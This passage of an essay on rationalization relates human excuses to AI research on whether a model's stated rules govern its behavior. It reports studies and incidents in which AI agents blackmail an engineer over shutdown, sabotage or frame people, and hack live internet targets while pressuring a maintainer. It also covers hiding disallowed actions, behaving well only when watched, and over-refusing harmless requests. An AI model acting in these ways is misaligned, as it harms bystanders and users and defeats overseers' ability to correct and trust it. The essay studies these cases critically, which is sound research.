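Their simplest measure compares how often a model endorses a principle in general with how often its choices in the scenarios fit that principle:

D = |P(principle | scenario) − P(principle)|

If a model endorses a principle in nine out of ten rewordings of the question but follows it in only half of the scenarios, D is |0.5 − 0.9| = 0.4. D averaged 0.37 for GPT-4.1 and 0.36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. GPT-4.1 did worst on questions about reciprocity, where D averaged 0.62. The researchers left out Claude 3.7 Sonnet because it stayed neutral on 84 percent of the general questions, although it made choices in the scenarios.

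Some of these gaps don't show that the model broke a principle. Someone who would sacrifice one person to save five hasn't said whether they would sacrifice two. Another question was whether people put looks before money when choosing a partner, which concerns people's preferences rather than the model's values.

In one scenario, GPT-4.1 had to answer as Peter, who is attractive and earns $80,000. It preferred a very attractive woman who earned less than he did to an average-looking woman who earned more. In another, it answered as Kate, who had the same looks and income, and it preferred the average-looking man who earned more. It explained Kate's choice by compatibility and long-term stability. These reasons would have applied equally to Peter, and the explanation never mentioned sex, the only thing the researchers had changed.

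Gu and colleagues advise people who use the models through a website to start a new session for every question because, they say, a model often tends to stay consistent with its earlier answers in the same session. They don't report how large this effect is. If they are right, part of the gap exists because the model's stated principle isn't in its context when it chooses, and giving it a saved note of that principle might narrow the gap.

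This kind of gap would matter more in a model that can do real damage. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, was measuring how well models can hack. *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026) reports that AI agents tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and invented online identities to pressure its maintainer. The institute's technical paper, quoted in Willison (2026), counted 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 122 attempts and found no sign of real harm. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) adds that its model Claude Mythos 5 was running without its usual safeguards against hacking and that the testers had deliberately given it internet access.

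Anthropic attributes the incidents partly to "motivated reasoning" and to a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. A model that behaves like this might still condemn such an attack if someone asked about it in a separate conversation. If it did, it would not have broken a commitment, because it could not read that answer during the attack. But it would have done something during a task that it correctly judged to be wrong when asked.

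Researchers could test whether stating the judgment helps by asking the model for it, then setting the task in the same conversation. If the model attacked less often, the stated judgment would have some effect on its behavior, and the problem would be that nothing had prompted the model to make it earlier. If it attacked just as often, loading the judgment from a saved note would probably not help either.

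### Training the rule and the behavior to match

Developers usually train a model by scoring its answers one at a time, so it can learn to describe a sensible policy without learning to follow it. *Self-CTRL* (Pres, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) proposes scoring the model's description of its policy together with its responses to requests.

Their method uses pairs of questions. One asks the model how it handles a type of request, such as those that could involve discrimination. The other is an actual request of that type. The model answers each without seeing its answer to the other, and a scorer then judges how well the two answers fit. If *r* is the rule the model states, *b* is its behavior, and φ(r, b) is the score, training tries to maximize

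E[φ(r, b)]

which is the average score over the rules and responses that the model tends to produce.

The researchers first tried this with coins. They trained a model to simulate flips of 100 named coins, each with its own chance of heads, and asked it to state those chances. Suppose the model's flips of one coin come up heads 70 times in 100, but it says the chance is 50 percent. The score is the average log probability that the stated chance gives to the flips:

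stating 50%: 0.7 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.5 ≈ −0.69

stating 70%: 0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.3 ln 0.3 ≈ −0.61

The second score is higher, so training pushes the model toward saying 70 percent. The model could also remove the mismatch by still saying 50 percent and changing its flips until half of them were heads. Pres and colleagues call changing the stated percentage explanation training and changing the flips behavior training.

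For the coins, the researchers used only explanation training. They tested the model on ten coins it had learned to flip but had never practiced describing. Agreement between its stated chances and its own flips, measured by R², rose from 0.24 to 0.64. An R² of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the stated chances were no more accurate than giving the average chance for every coin.

No formula can check whether a response follows a rule written in English, so Pres and colleagues used a jury of eight copies of Llama 3.1 8B, the model they were training. They told each copy to judge from a different moral outlook, such as utilitarianism or opposition to it, and φ was the average verdict. They wanted to discourage vague rules because, in earlier attempts, the model had drifted toward principles like "be safe", which fit almost any response. Jurors with different outlooks should disagree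 about whether a response follows such a rule.

A model could also be perfectly consistent by refusing every request and saying that it does so. To prevent this, behavior training gave extra reward for engaging with a request unless the stated rule called for a refusal.

At each step of explanation training, the model writes eight candidate rules. The jury scores them all against the same response, and training makes the rules with above-average scores more likely. Behavior training works the same way, except that the model writes eight responses and the jury scores them against one rule.

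One of the test requests came with a set of university applications. The user wanted the model to look for signs of "cultural fit" and point out minority applicants who might struggle with the program's traditional values. Both kinds of training removed the mismatch between the model's rule and its response:

| | What the model says it will not produce | How it responds | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
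| Before training | content that promotes violence, harassment or discrimination | offers to assess the applicants | 0 |
| After explanation training | suicide instructions, recipes for explosives, public figures' home addresses | asks for the applications, with a warning that fit is hard to judge | 1 |
| After behavior training | hate speech, personal attacks, instructions for discriminating | refuses, and offers help with assessing applicants fairly | 1 |

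### Which side gives way

Only behavior training could make a stated reason binding, because only it changes the behavior to fit the reason. De Bruin and Strijbos would call this upward self-regulation, as when Josephine buys only stockings with the pattern she praised. Explanation training is downward self-regulation, since it changes the stated reason to fit the behavior. A model trained this way resembles the manager who redescribes his reason with every new request, except that the manager wants to avoid an awkward commitment and the model has only become better at describing what it does.

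That is still useful to anyone who needs to know what a model will do. To test it, the researchers gave the model's stated rules to another company's model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which wrote new requests near each rule's boundary. Before training, Llama refused only 36 percent of the requests it should have refused under its own rule. After explanation training, it refused 92 percent and still answered 99 percent of the requests its rule allowed.

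Behavior training mainly affected safety. On HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, the model's failure rate fell from 15.0 to 0.5 percent. Refusals of harmless requests rose from 1 to 10 percent in a sample of ordinary conversations. Pres and colleagues say the training did not substantially increase such refusals, but users would probably notice if an assistant turned down one harmless request in ten.

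The fall in the failure rate doesn't show that the model was following its rule. The model doesn't see the rule when it responds, so the rule can affect its behavior only through the weights. Training could instead have made the model more cautious in general, and two of the paper's other results suggest that it did.

For one of them, the researchers trained a comparison model by rewarding responses that it would endorse, without showing the judge any stated rule. On the test with Gemini's requests, this model did slightly better than the behavior-trained model, which refused 62 percent of the requests it should have refused.

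For the other, Gemini predicted whether the model would refuse each of 400 borderline requests, sometimes after reading the model's rule and sometimes not. The researchers measured the benefit of reading the rule as a share of the greatest possible improvement:

(accuracy with rule − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

After explanation training, the result was 0.81. After behavior training it was −0.29, which means that reading the rule made the predictions worse. Without the rule Gemini was right 78.5 percent of the time, so with it Gemini must have been right about

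0.785 − 0.29 × (1 − 0.785) ≈ 72%

of the time. Pres and colleagues suggest that the model's rules were vague to begin with, so training the model to satisfy them pushed it toward generally careful behavior and not toward anything specific to the rules.

A clearer test would start with two copies of the model that have the same weights and give them different rules for the same type of request. One rule might forbid any comment on an applicant's background, and the other might allow such comments but forbid ranking the applicants. If each copy then followed its own rule, the difference in behavior would come from the content of the rules. Researchers could supply the rules themselves, because behavior training can use any rule as its fixed point, but an inserted rule would no longer be the model's own reason.

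Both kinds of training also need requests where the rule makes a difference. Nobody can tell whether the new vegetarian means what she says by watching her eat at a restaurant that serves no meat. When the researchers tried the method on another model, Qwen3-8B, it complied with nearly everything from the start, so its responses showed that its rules permitted compliance but almost never tested what they forbade. Its consistency scores rose, but its rules remained a poor guide to what it would refuse.

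### When the rule is bad

The consistency score measures whether behavior fits a stated rule, not whether the rule is good. Behavior training made Llama safer because the rules it stated were mostly stricter than its behavior. If Llama had stated that it would help universities screen out applicants from unfamiliar backgrounds, the same procedure would have rewarded it for doing so. Similarly, Dana's excuses about the wrong change would not become better reasons if she acted on them every week.

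Explanation training can lead a model to state a rule that permits its bad behavior. In another of the paper's examples, a user asked for a company policy that would give an AI assistant ultimate control over which projects to prioritize, and the model wrote one both before and after explanation training. After the training, its rule for requests about human control over AI prohibited only things like instructions for hacking credit card systems and descriptions of suicide methods. All eight jurors decided that the response complied with the rule. They should have answered "no", because their instructions were to do so if a rule was not relevant to the request. The researchers acknowledge that juror models this small gave noisy verdicts.

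Several of the same researchers make the general case for such methods in *Position* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026). They argue that many failures are invisible in a single answer. For example, a model that agrees with whatever the user seems to believe may look reasonable in each conversation, and the problem shows only when conversations are compared. They want developers to train directly on such comparisons, including the comparison between what a model says about itself and what it does. They also expect a well-behaved model to be easier to explain, and a model that explains itself well to be easier to control.

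The Llama results only partly support this. Training in both directions at once worked well, producing a model that refused 91 percent of the requests its rules forbade and failed on 3.5 percent of HarmBench. But behavior training alone made the model's rules less useful for predicting its behavior than they had been before.

The position paper warns that a model could behave badly in a consistent way, for example by adopting a coherent policy of appearing well-behaved whenever someone is checking. Strong pressure to be consistent might also encourage a model to form a stable picture of itself, which could help it recognize when it is being tested. The paper cites work by Africa and Mani in which consistency training made models more sycophantic (more inclined to tell users what they want to hear).

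In reply, Pres and colleagues argue that a model trained to describe itself faithfully might report that it meant to deceive. That would be valuable, but it would work only if the training carried over to behavior that the model shows rarely or only under pressure. In the Llama experiments, the researchers did not test deliberately adversarial requests, and they expect their method to miss rare behavior.

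### Explanations that keep up with behavior

A model's behavior keeps changing during training, so an accurate explanation of it may become outdated. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) found in *Introspective Coupling* that developers do not always have to correct a model's self-descriptions after each change.

They gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions, some with a hint such as "Hint: A", and recorded whether removing the hint changed its answer. They then trained the model to predict whether its own answer would change, using the recorded results as the correct answers. A second part of the training objective kept the model's behavior close to the original model's, but it still shifted somewhat. On some questions, the trained model no longer followed a hint that the original had followed.

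On those questions, the trained model's explanations matched its new behavior 79 percent of the time when the old and new behavior called for different explanations. A model imitating its training data, which came from the original model, would have given explanations in which removing the hint changes the answer. The match rate was 82 percent for judging people's conduct in personal disputes and 63 percent for predicting how a user's stated role would affect refusals.

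This happened only when the training also kept the behavior roughly the same. Otherwise, the behavior changed more, and the explanations fitted the original model better than the current one. Guo and colleagues conclude that the training answers have to stay reasonably close to what the model currently does. They also report that the explanations still matched the model's behavior when they trained it on new behavior at the same time, without updating the explanations in the training data.

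To see why, they copied parts of the model's internal activity from one question to another. When a copy changed the answer, it tended to change the explanation to match. The correlation was 0.89, compared with 0.53 in the model whose behavior had drifted freely. The model therefore seems to use some of the same internal processing to answer the question and to predict its own answer.

This result is promising for honest self-description, but it shows explanations following behavior rather than binding it. If further training made the model follow hints more often, its explanations would change to reflect that, but they wouldn't restrain the behavior. Similarly, a parent who accurately says "I put work first" every time he stays late is easier to predict than one who keeps promising to come home, but he doesn't spend any more time with his children.

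The researchers changed how the model processed the question, which affected both its answer and its explanation. They did not change the explanation and look for an effect on the answer, so the experiment doesn't show that training a model to give a different explanation would change its behavior through the shared processing.

### Training on reasons

The most direct evidence that reasons can shape a model's later behavior comes from Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to stop Claude from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas. In one dilemma, the model learned that an engineer who was about to shut it down was having an affair, and some models used this to blackmail him. In the others, the model could sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22 percent of cases on average.

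The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the assistant did not give in to temptation. This reduced the rate of misbehavior only to 15 percent. They then generated new responses to such dilemmas with an extra instruction, such as to think carefully about the role of AI and be open about uncertainty. They removed this instruction before training the model on the responses. The assistant in these responses still refused every temptation, but now usually explained its ethical reasons. After training on the best version of these responses, the model misbehaved in about 3 percent of cases. Results were similar when all the training sets were the same size.

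This study resembles the invented coffee experiment more than most do. The assistant made the same choice in both sets of examples, and only what it said about the choice was meant to differ. The reasons were part of the visible reply because the researchers had switched off hidden reasoning. But the instruction could have improved the responses in other ways, such as by making the assistant calmer or more thorough, so the reasons may not explain all of the improvement.

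The model was also trained on examples that looked much less like the test, in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave advice but had nothing to gain or lose. After about 3 million tokens of this advice, the model did as well on the test as it had after about 85 million tokens of examples in which the assistant faced the dilemma itself. The advice also improved the model's results on a broader check of its behavior, which the other training had not. Giving someone else good reasons to resist temptation seems to have made the model more likely to resist it too.

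The quality of the advice mattered. Claude Sonnet 4 drafted each reply and then rewrote it to fit Anthropic's constitution for Claude, a document that sets out the values and character the company wants Claude to have. The model misbehaved in about 1 percent of cases with the rewriting and 19 percent without it.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories in which an AI behaves well and the narrator explains why. In one experiment, this reduced the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 percent, although the stories were not about blackmail. But the models still answered differently when asked "What does Claude think?" than when asked "What do you think?" In Pettit's terms, they had learned to report Claude's values more reliably than to avow them. The same gap appeared in Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released to the public.

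These experiments show that training on reasons can change a model's behavior in new conversations, but they don't show that the model follows one particular reason over another. The researchers tried instructions that emphasized honesty, deference to humans, respect for rules and several other values, and a combination worked best. All of these values count against blackmail, so a model that avoids it could be following any of them. To find out which reason a model had learned, the researchers would have to test it where the reasons conflict, for example where being honest with a user means disobeying a manager.

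It is also unclear how well such training generalizes. Kutasov and colleagues say they can't rule out harmful behavior in situations their tests don't cover. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes for another Anthropic team that the company increasingly needs to study its models' inner workings, partly to anticipate how training will shape their alignment. The update also mentions notable misbehavior by Claude and other AI systems, including hacking aimed at real people and attempts to cover up disallowed actions. This misbehavior doesn't contradict the results on blackmail, since training on reasons could generalize better than training on cases and still not generalize very far. Anthropic had used its new methods on every Claude model released from Opus 4.5 onward, so Mythos 5 had presumably learned from data of this kind before it took unauthorized actions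 on the live internet.

Another difficulty, which Lindsey mentions, is that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. If models increasingly decide what to do this way, developers will have fewer stated reasons to compare with behavior, and a model could keep giving the reasons it learned in training while something else determines its behavior.

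### Who picks the reasons

Anthropic chose the reasons in these experiments. Claude wrote most of the sentences, but the company wrote the constitution, chose the dilemmas, told Claude how to improve its replies and discarded the examples in which the assistant gave in. If Claude drafted a poor reason, the company could delete it before training a model on it. The new vegetarian can't do this, because her friends heard her give animal suffering as her reason, and she now has to act on it or take it back in front of them.

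Behavior training in Self-CTRL leaves more to the model, because the model has to follow a rule that it stated itself. But the researchers still chose the topics, asked for specific rules instead of general principles, and decided what the jury would reward. They also had to choose whether training would change what the model said or how it behaved.

A developer could give the model a larger role in its own training by collecting the reasons it gives users and training it to act on all of them. This would be closer to how a person comes to act on reasons she has stated, but it would also train the model to act on its bad excuses. The reasons could also conflict. If the model told one employee that commutes matter most and another that the team comes first, someone would have to decide which reason it should act on.

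## When does a reason given after the fact become a real reason?

The new vegetarian gave up meat because her friend did, and that stays true even if she spends ten years telling people she stopped because of how farms treat animals. Similarly, when a model recommends that Priya work from home and then cites a long commute, the explanation doesn't change what produced the recommendation. But animal suffering may be why the vegetarian refuses meat now. We would need evidence about her behavior to find out, and even then we would need a separate argument about eating meat to decide whether it is a good reason.

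### Growing into a reason

Summers points out that even a true explanation can be a poor one. In his example, a guest leaves a party abruptly and says he is going to see a friend. This is true, but the friend is his drug dealer and he is an addict. The vegetarian may already have had some faint concern for animals when she first answered "ethics". If so, her answer gave part of the truth but left out most of it.

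Summers still thinks we would lose something if people who don't know why they act shrugged when asked. Someone who gives a reason for one act endorses it as a reason for others. If he says he bought a book because he wants to mark it up as he reads, he is claiming that this counts in favor of buying a book, though other things may count against it. For most buyers, "because it's purple" would not count in favor at all. Once someone has endorsed a reason in general, she comes under what Summers calls the "practical pressure of rational consistency".

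The vegetarian feels this pressure when somebody asks her about eggs. If hens suffer too, she can give up eggs, explain why eggs are different, or admit that suffering matters less to her than she said. After a few dozen such questions, she will know much better which reasons she is prepared to act on. She would not have faced these choices if she had only said "I just don't eat meat".

Applying a reason consistently doesn't show that the reason is good, and people can adopt a reason to justify a judgment that was shaped by something irrelevant. Schwitzgebel and Ellis describe experiments in which the order of a set of moral dilemmas affected people's verdicts. People then endorsed general principles that made those verdicts look reasonable, and professional philosophers did so at least as readily as anyone else. A philosopher who went on to apply her principle consistently would still be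 influenced by the order in which she happened to read the dilemmas.

Summers also claims that giving reasons can join options that were merely permissible into a meaningful pattern. Suppose a man has walked to work since his car broke down, and tells a colleague that he likes to see the neighborhood. Giving this reason may lead him to vary his route and stop to talk to people, and then he really is walking to see the neighborhood.

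The vegetarian in Summers's story also had to be convinced by the concerns she cited. Someone could repeat a reason for years without being convinced by it. The experiments on altered answers give Summers's claim only limited support, because people often kept an opinion they had defended but did not apply it to related questions.

Schwitzgebel and Ellis allow for a similar change in beliefs, which they call "basis shifting". Someone embraces a conclusion out of bias, then looks into it and happens to find fully satisfactory grounds, which become the new basis of her opinion. They add that a philosopher who recognizes bias in her past might defend her present views this way, sometimes reasonably. But anyone who has rationalized would like to believe this about herself, so it helps to have a way to check.

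### Testing the vegetarian

Suppose her friend goes back to eating meat. If she still avoids meat because of his example, she will probably start eating it again too. If she doesn't, she is no longer following his example, though she may be keeping to her diet out of habit or concern about what people would say.

A new case can distinguish these motives. Concern for animals gives her a reason to avoid leather but much less reason to avoid cultured meat, which companies grow from animal cells without slaughtering an animal. Someone who has only lost the taste for meat might refuse cultured meat but still wear leather. The case has to be new to her, because if her friends have already settled what vegetarians do about leather, she may just be copying them.

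Finally, suppose she learns, improbably, that farm animals feel nothing. If their suffering was her reason, she should now see much less wrong with eating meat. If she says the same evening that the real problem is the climate, and is as sure as before that eating meat is wrong, she was probably avoiding it for some other reason.

| What keeps her off meat | Her friend goes back to meat | Leather and cultured meat | Farm animals turn out to feel nothing |
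|---|---|---|---|
| Her friend's example | probably goes back too | does as he does | carries on while he does |
| Habit or taste | carries on | wears leather, refuses cultured meat | carries on |
| Fear of looking inconsistent | carries on in company | does what her friends would accept | carries on until she can explain the change |
| Concern for animals | carries on | avoids leather, accepts cultured meat | feels free to eat meat |

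Schwitzgebel and Ellis propose two similar checks on beliefs. The first asks whether the person would have been about as confident without the justification she gave. The second asks whether she would have found that justification good enough if she hadn't favored the conclusion. Showing the vegetarian that animals feel nothing is one way to do the first check. Her friend's return to meat roughly does the second, if his example was all that inclined her toward the diet.

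In well-known interviews by the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, people's reasons failed one after another. Haidt told people about a brother and sister who sleep together once, in secret, and are glad they did. Most people judged it wrong. Someone might mention birth defects, and the interviewer would remind her that the pair had used two kinds of contraception. She would then say it would harm their relationship, though the story says it didn't. Eventually she might say she knew it was wrong but couldn't explain why. Other researchers dispute what these interviews show, but if Haidt is right, people's judgments didn't depend on any of the reasons they gave.

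Schwitzgebel and Ellis acknowledge that neither check is conclusive. A vegetarian who worried about both animals and the climate from the start can lose one reason and still reasonably keep her diet. And someone who badly wants a conclusion may give it up when she can't find even a halfway plausible argument for it, so she will appear to have been following her reasons all along. The vegetarian's motives may also be mixed, partly concern for animals and partly habit. But if she keeps to her diet without her friend, gives up leather, tries the cultured burger, and would eat meat if animals felt nothing, it would be unreasonable to insist that she is still only copying him.

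### Testing a language model

The same tests work on a model, with some changes. Suppose an assistant recommended letting Priya work from home on Fridays, mainly because the manager's message made it obvious that he wanted to say yes. The assistant then wrote a note, still in its context window, saying that a long commute is a good reason to work from home. An experimenter could run Tom's request with the note in place and change only the manager's apparent wishes, so that he now seems to want to say no, just as the friend went back to meat. If the recommendation changes too, the note has not replaced the original influence. The experimenter could also delete the note, which nobody can do to a person's memory, and see whether the recommendation changes.

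For a new case, the experimenter could use an employee whose file mentions a two-hour commute but who moved next door to the office last month. Like cultured meat, this case looks familiar but lacks the feature that mattered. An assistant will approve the request if it reacts to the phrase "two-hour commute", but not if it follows the reason.

It is harder to test what happens when the reason turns out to be false. The experimenter could add a staff survey showing that people with long commutes are happier and less tired when they come in. An assistant that had been acting on the reason should then give commutes less weight. But models often change their answers in response to objections that should barely affect them, so a change here would be weak evidence. The experimenter could compare the survey's effect with that of an equally firm correction to an irrelevant fact, such as the year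 Tom joined the company. Only the extra effect of the survey would count as evidence that the assistant was following its reason.

A model that learned its rule through training has no note to delete. Reward first produced its behavior, so the closest thing to the friend's return to meat is a conversation with no sign that anyone is scoring the answers. To test a new case, the experimenter needs a request that the rule allows but that resembles the ones it forbids. Llama would probably have done badly on such requests after the behavior training in Self-CTRL, since it began refusing more harmless requests.

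If a user tells the trained model that the reason behind its rule is false, the model may well keep following the rule, and a developer may prefer this. The vegetarian can read about farms for a month before she changes her diet, but a chatbot often can't check what a stranger types. It should not explain how to make a nerve agent just because the stranger says the substance is harmless. The rule then works more like Pettit's pledge than like an avowed belief, since it doesn't allow for a change of mind. That may make the model safer, but it also means that the model's behavior depends on the rule and not on the reason for it.

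Nobody seems to have run all three tests on a language model. Passing them would show that a model's choices depend on the consideration it cites. For that consideration to be a motivating reason, the model must also act in light of it, and whether it does depends on whether models have motives at all.

### Can saying so make it so?

Suppose the vegetarian passes every test, so animal suffering is now her motivating reason. If animal suffering doesn't actually count against eating meat, could she make it count by announcing it as her reason or deciding to live by it?

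Philosophers who deny that a reason given after the fact can become a real one usually rely on the bootstrapping objection, which Michael Bratman set out in a 1987 book on intention. Broome's short version (2005, *Have We Reason to Do as Rationality Requires?*) is that you can't give yourself a reason to pursue an end just by adopting it, because the end may be "pointless, stupid or harmful".

Bratman has since restated the objection, in a passage that Smith (2015), in *One dogma of philosophy of action*, quotes, using someone who decides against his own better judgment. The parent who keeps working late can play this part. Suppose he thinks he has 10 points of reason to spend the evening with his children and 8 to stay at the office. He stays anyway, and tells his spouse that the report can't wait. If deciding this, or saying it, added 3 points of reason, the case for staying would come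 to

8 + 3 = 11

and he would now be right to stay. He could turn a bad decision into a good one just by making it.

Yet something is wrong if he says that he will finish the report tonight, knows that he can't finish it without staying, and goes to the cinema. Broome's explanation is that rationality rules out the combination. It requires

(if he intends to finish, then he intends to stay)

as a whole. He can meet this requirement by staying, or by giving up on finishing tonight. It does not follow that, because he intends to finish, he has a reason to stay. Broome compares this to a familiar mistake about necessity. Necessarily, anyone who eats no meat eats no steak. The vegetarian eats no meat, but that doesn't make it necessary that she eats no steak, since she could have ordered one.

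Having a reason to do one thing or another doesn't mean you have a reason to do each. In Broome's example, you have good reason to avoid feeling hungry this afternoon. Eating the lunch in front of you would prevent hunger, and so would killing yourself, but you have no reason to kill yourself.

Normative binding has the same either-or form. Tom can fairly object if the manager ignores the reason he gave for approving Priya's request, but the manager can answer the objection by approving Tom's request too or by openly taking the reason back. Tom's objection therefore doesn't depend on whether a long commute is a good reason to work from home. Dana, who kept the wrong change, told herself that turnabout was fair. She could be consistent either by keeping the next $20 bill too or by dropping the excuse, but she has good reason only to drop the excuse. So a stated reason can bind someone normatively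 without being a normative reason for anything.

Broome is unsure whether we have a reason to meet even the either-or requirement. Someone who offers his left hand for a handshake breaks a convention, but we can still ask whether he had any reason to follow it. Rationality may likewise require things of us that we have no reason to do. Even then, Tom would have a complaint, because he relied on what the manager said.

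Smith thinks philosophers have turned the bootstrapping objection into a dogma. Its standard examples involve intentions that are evil, weak-willed or badly thought out, and he considers these a poor basis for judging intentions in general. He argues that such examples can't show that sound intentions give people no reasons, but he doesn't argue that sound intentions do give them reasons. The criticism is fair, but it does little to support a reason invented after the fact, which seldom comes from sound deliberation. It might support the vegetarian's reason later, once she has thought the matter through.

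Piller (2013) goes further in *The Bootstrapping Objection*, arguing that the objection fails in all its versions. But his opening example should trouble most rationalizers. A philosopher with few publications believes, against the evidence, that he is better than average. Better-than-average philosophers end up with good publication records, so he concludes that his luck will change. He reasons well from an irrational belief, and Piller concludes that "if you put irrationality in, you will not get rationality out".

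He also shows that a belief can't support itself if we understand reasons in terms of probability. On that view, evidence for a claim is whatever makes the claim more probable. The rule for updating on a new degree of belief in *p* gives

P_new(p) = P(p | p) × P_new(p) + P(p | not p) × P_new(not p)

Since P(p | p) is 1 and P(p | not p) is 0, the right-hand side equals P_new(p), and the probability of p has not gone up. Repeatedly telling people that farming is cruel gives the vegetarian no new evidence that it is.

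### What a statement can add

A statement can still change what there is reason to do by changing the situation around an act, most clearly when other people rely on it. When Tom signs a lease because of what the manager said, the manager acquires a reason to treat him accordingly, or at least to make amends. Chang (2013) makes the same point in *Commitments, Reasons, and the Will* about someone who leads a partner to count on her and then stops being committed to him. She still has to deal with his expectations.

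These reasons are real but narrow. The vegetarian has a reason to eat the lentil pie her friend spent the afternoon making for her, even if she decided this morning that meat is fine. That reason has nothing to do with animals, and she could have avoided it by phoning ahead to say she had changed her mind. Nobody relied on the excuses Dana made to herself, so they gave her no reason of this kind.

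Another reply is that sticking to a decision has some value. Bratman has come to defend a version of this. Stanford News (2018) reports his view that coherence in our plans is more than a convenience, because people can't govern themselves without some of it. In an example he takes from Jean-Paul Sartre, a young man in wartime must choose between staying with his mother and joining the Free French, and he can't rank the two. He decides to stay, then reconsiders and leaves. Each decision expresses something he values, so he is governing himself at each moment. But Bratman (2017), in *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time*, argues that by switching he governs himself less well over time than if he had stuck with his first choice.

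Bratman compares a person who carries out a plan to a group of people acting together. On Monday she counts on her later self to follow through, and on Friday she sees herself as finishing what she began. Bratman disagrees with some philosophers' suggestion that she has struck a bargain with her later self, because her earlier self won't be around on Friday to respond if her later self breaks it.

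This gives the vegetarian some reason to keep to her diet when her reasons for and against it are hard to compare. It gives her much less reason if she discovers that she was wrong. Bratman says that someone who sticks to a plan despite conclusive reason to change it is merely stubborn. She may also be able to change her diet while keeping a larger plan. A law student who switches from criminal law to tort law still plans to become a lawyer, and the vegetarian could start eating meat from a well-run farm as part of a lasting plan to treat animals decently. Sticking to a plan also doesn't always count as governing oneself. Ulysses had himself tied to the mast so that he could not follow the sirens' song. This controlled his behavior, but Bratman denies that he was governing himself while he strained at the ropes. The same might be true of a vegetarian who refuses meat only because she has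 arranged to be humiliated if she eats it.

Chang herself proposes that people can sometimes create a reason by an act of will. She compares this to inventing a word. If a teacher stipulates that "glig" means clearly written, interesting and insightful, it means that for her. Similarly, Chang thinks that committing to a person means willing his needs to be reasons for you. When Harry is in the hospital and the nurses have disappeared, his full bedpan is no special concern of a woman who has only been dating him, but if she commits herself to him, his need becomes a reason for her to empty it.

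Chang limits this power to create reasons, which looks like what the bootstrapping objection forbids. People can create such reasons only when the reasons they already have "run out", either because these don't settle which option is better or because they favor one option, but not by a definite amount. The created reason can never reverse a verdict based on the other reasons. A cancer researcher close to developing a vaccine, who has most reason to keep her kidney, can give herself some reason to donate it to Harry but can't make donating it the right choice. A Mafioso can't make it right to shoot a rival in the kneecaps by willing a reason to do it.

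Within those limits, the proposal fits Summers's point about merely permissible options. The manager's first two decisions left open what he should do about a colleague whose absence would mean a 5-point loss for the team. If nothing else settles that case, then on Chang's view he could settle it by putting his will behind commutes. He could not refuse Tom this way, because the reasons he already had favor granting Tom's request.

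Stating a reason may not involve any such act of will. Chang's commitments need no audience: a person can commit herself to Brad Pitt while alone in her living room, and can give up the commitment just as privately. The vegetarian, for her part, may talk about ethics over lunch without putting her will behind anything. But Chang does speak of creating reasons "by our willing or say-so" in a later paper, *Do We Have Normative Powers?* Some of Chang's conclusions are also hard to accept. She thinks that a woman who has committed herself to a violent husband has somewhat less reason to leave him than she would have had without the commitment, though she still ought to leave. Many people would say that the commitment does not weaken her reason to leave at all. In *Intentions and the Bootstrapping Objection*, Brunero also directs a new version of the objection at views like Chang's, among others,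 so restricting the power to open choices may not be enough to save her view.

The philosopher David Velleman starts from a person's description of herself, which is closer to a stated reason. He holds that people want to make sense to themselves, and that they often do so by acting like the person they have said they are. Once the vegetarian thinks of herself as someone who cares about animals, she would expect herself to refuse a steak and would be baffled if she ordered one. Her description therefore gives her a reason to act in line with it, and doing so makes it true. Strijbos and de Bruin say something similar about Josephine and her stockings. Hinchman (2014) also gives narrative a central place, arguing that it helps explain how an intention can rationally persist over time.

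Velleman's account explains well why people might feel drawn to live up to their words. But if Dana described herself as someone who takes whatever luck sends her, keeping the change would make sense. She could also make sense to herself by revising her self-description. Bratman doubts that a unifying story is fundamental and thinks the links between a person's plans matter more. At most, Velleman's account gives the vegetarian a reason to be intelligible. Whether she also has a reason to avoid meat depends on facts about the animals.

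### Living by a bad reason

Schwitzgebel and Ellis think the harm rationalization does to knowledge outweighs its benefits. They concede, though, that a science may benefit from people who defend unpopular theories no matter what. They also say it doesn't matter if the structure of benzene came to someone in a dream, as long as he can defend it afterwards.

One problem with rationalization is that someone who searches for reasons with a bias ends up more confident than her evidence justifies, even when she happens to be right. This is dangerous if she is deciding whether to convict a defendant. People also tend to notice others' rationalizations more than their own, so two people who disagree can come to distrust each other, and each one's distrust can then increase the other's.

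Giving a reason that isn't the real one also makes criticism ineffective. Normally a critic can question either a person's conclusion or her grounds for it. If she says the stock market will rise tomorrow because a man on television said so, a listener with no opinion about the market can still tell her that this is a poor basis for a prediction. But if the man on television isn't why she believes it, refuting that argument won't change her mind, and she will look for another. Her attempts to check her own reasoning also fail, because she is examining reasons that her belief doesn't depend on.

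This complaint about criticism applies mainly to reasons that don't bind causally. If the vegetarian has grown into her reason, so that she would go back to meat on learning that animals feel nothing, then a friend who disputes her claims about animals is disputing something that affects what she eats. But growing into a reason doesn't cure unwarranted confidence, and may spread it. Schwitzgebel and Ellis imagine Dana watching Julio keep extra change from a café worker. She remembers deciding that it was fine for her to keep the newspaper seller's money, sees no relevant difference, and concludes that it is fine for Julio. She has nothing to gain this time and draws the inference soberly, but its premise came from her wanting the $20.

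If Dana goes on to live by her excuse, consistency makes matters worse. Suppose, with invented figures, that cashiers hand her a $20 bill in place of a $1 bill ten times a year. If she always keeps it, she costs them

10 × $19 = $190

and if her conscience gets the better of her half the time, she costs them $95. Each lapse from her principle is a good thing for somebody.

But a bad motive doesn't always produce a harmful reason. In a 2002 study by Gordon Hodson, John Dovidio and Samuel Gaertner, which Schwitzgebel and Ellis describe, people rated college applicants who had either high test scores and mediocre school records or the reverse. When an applicant was Black, participants who scored high on a measure of prejudice tended to decide that whichever of the two was weaker mattered more.

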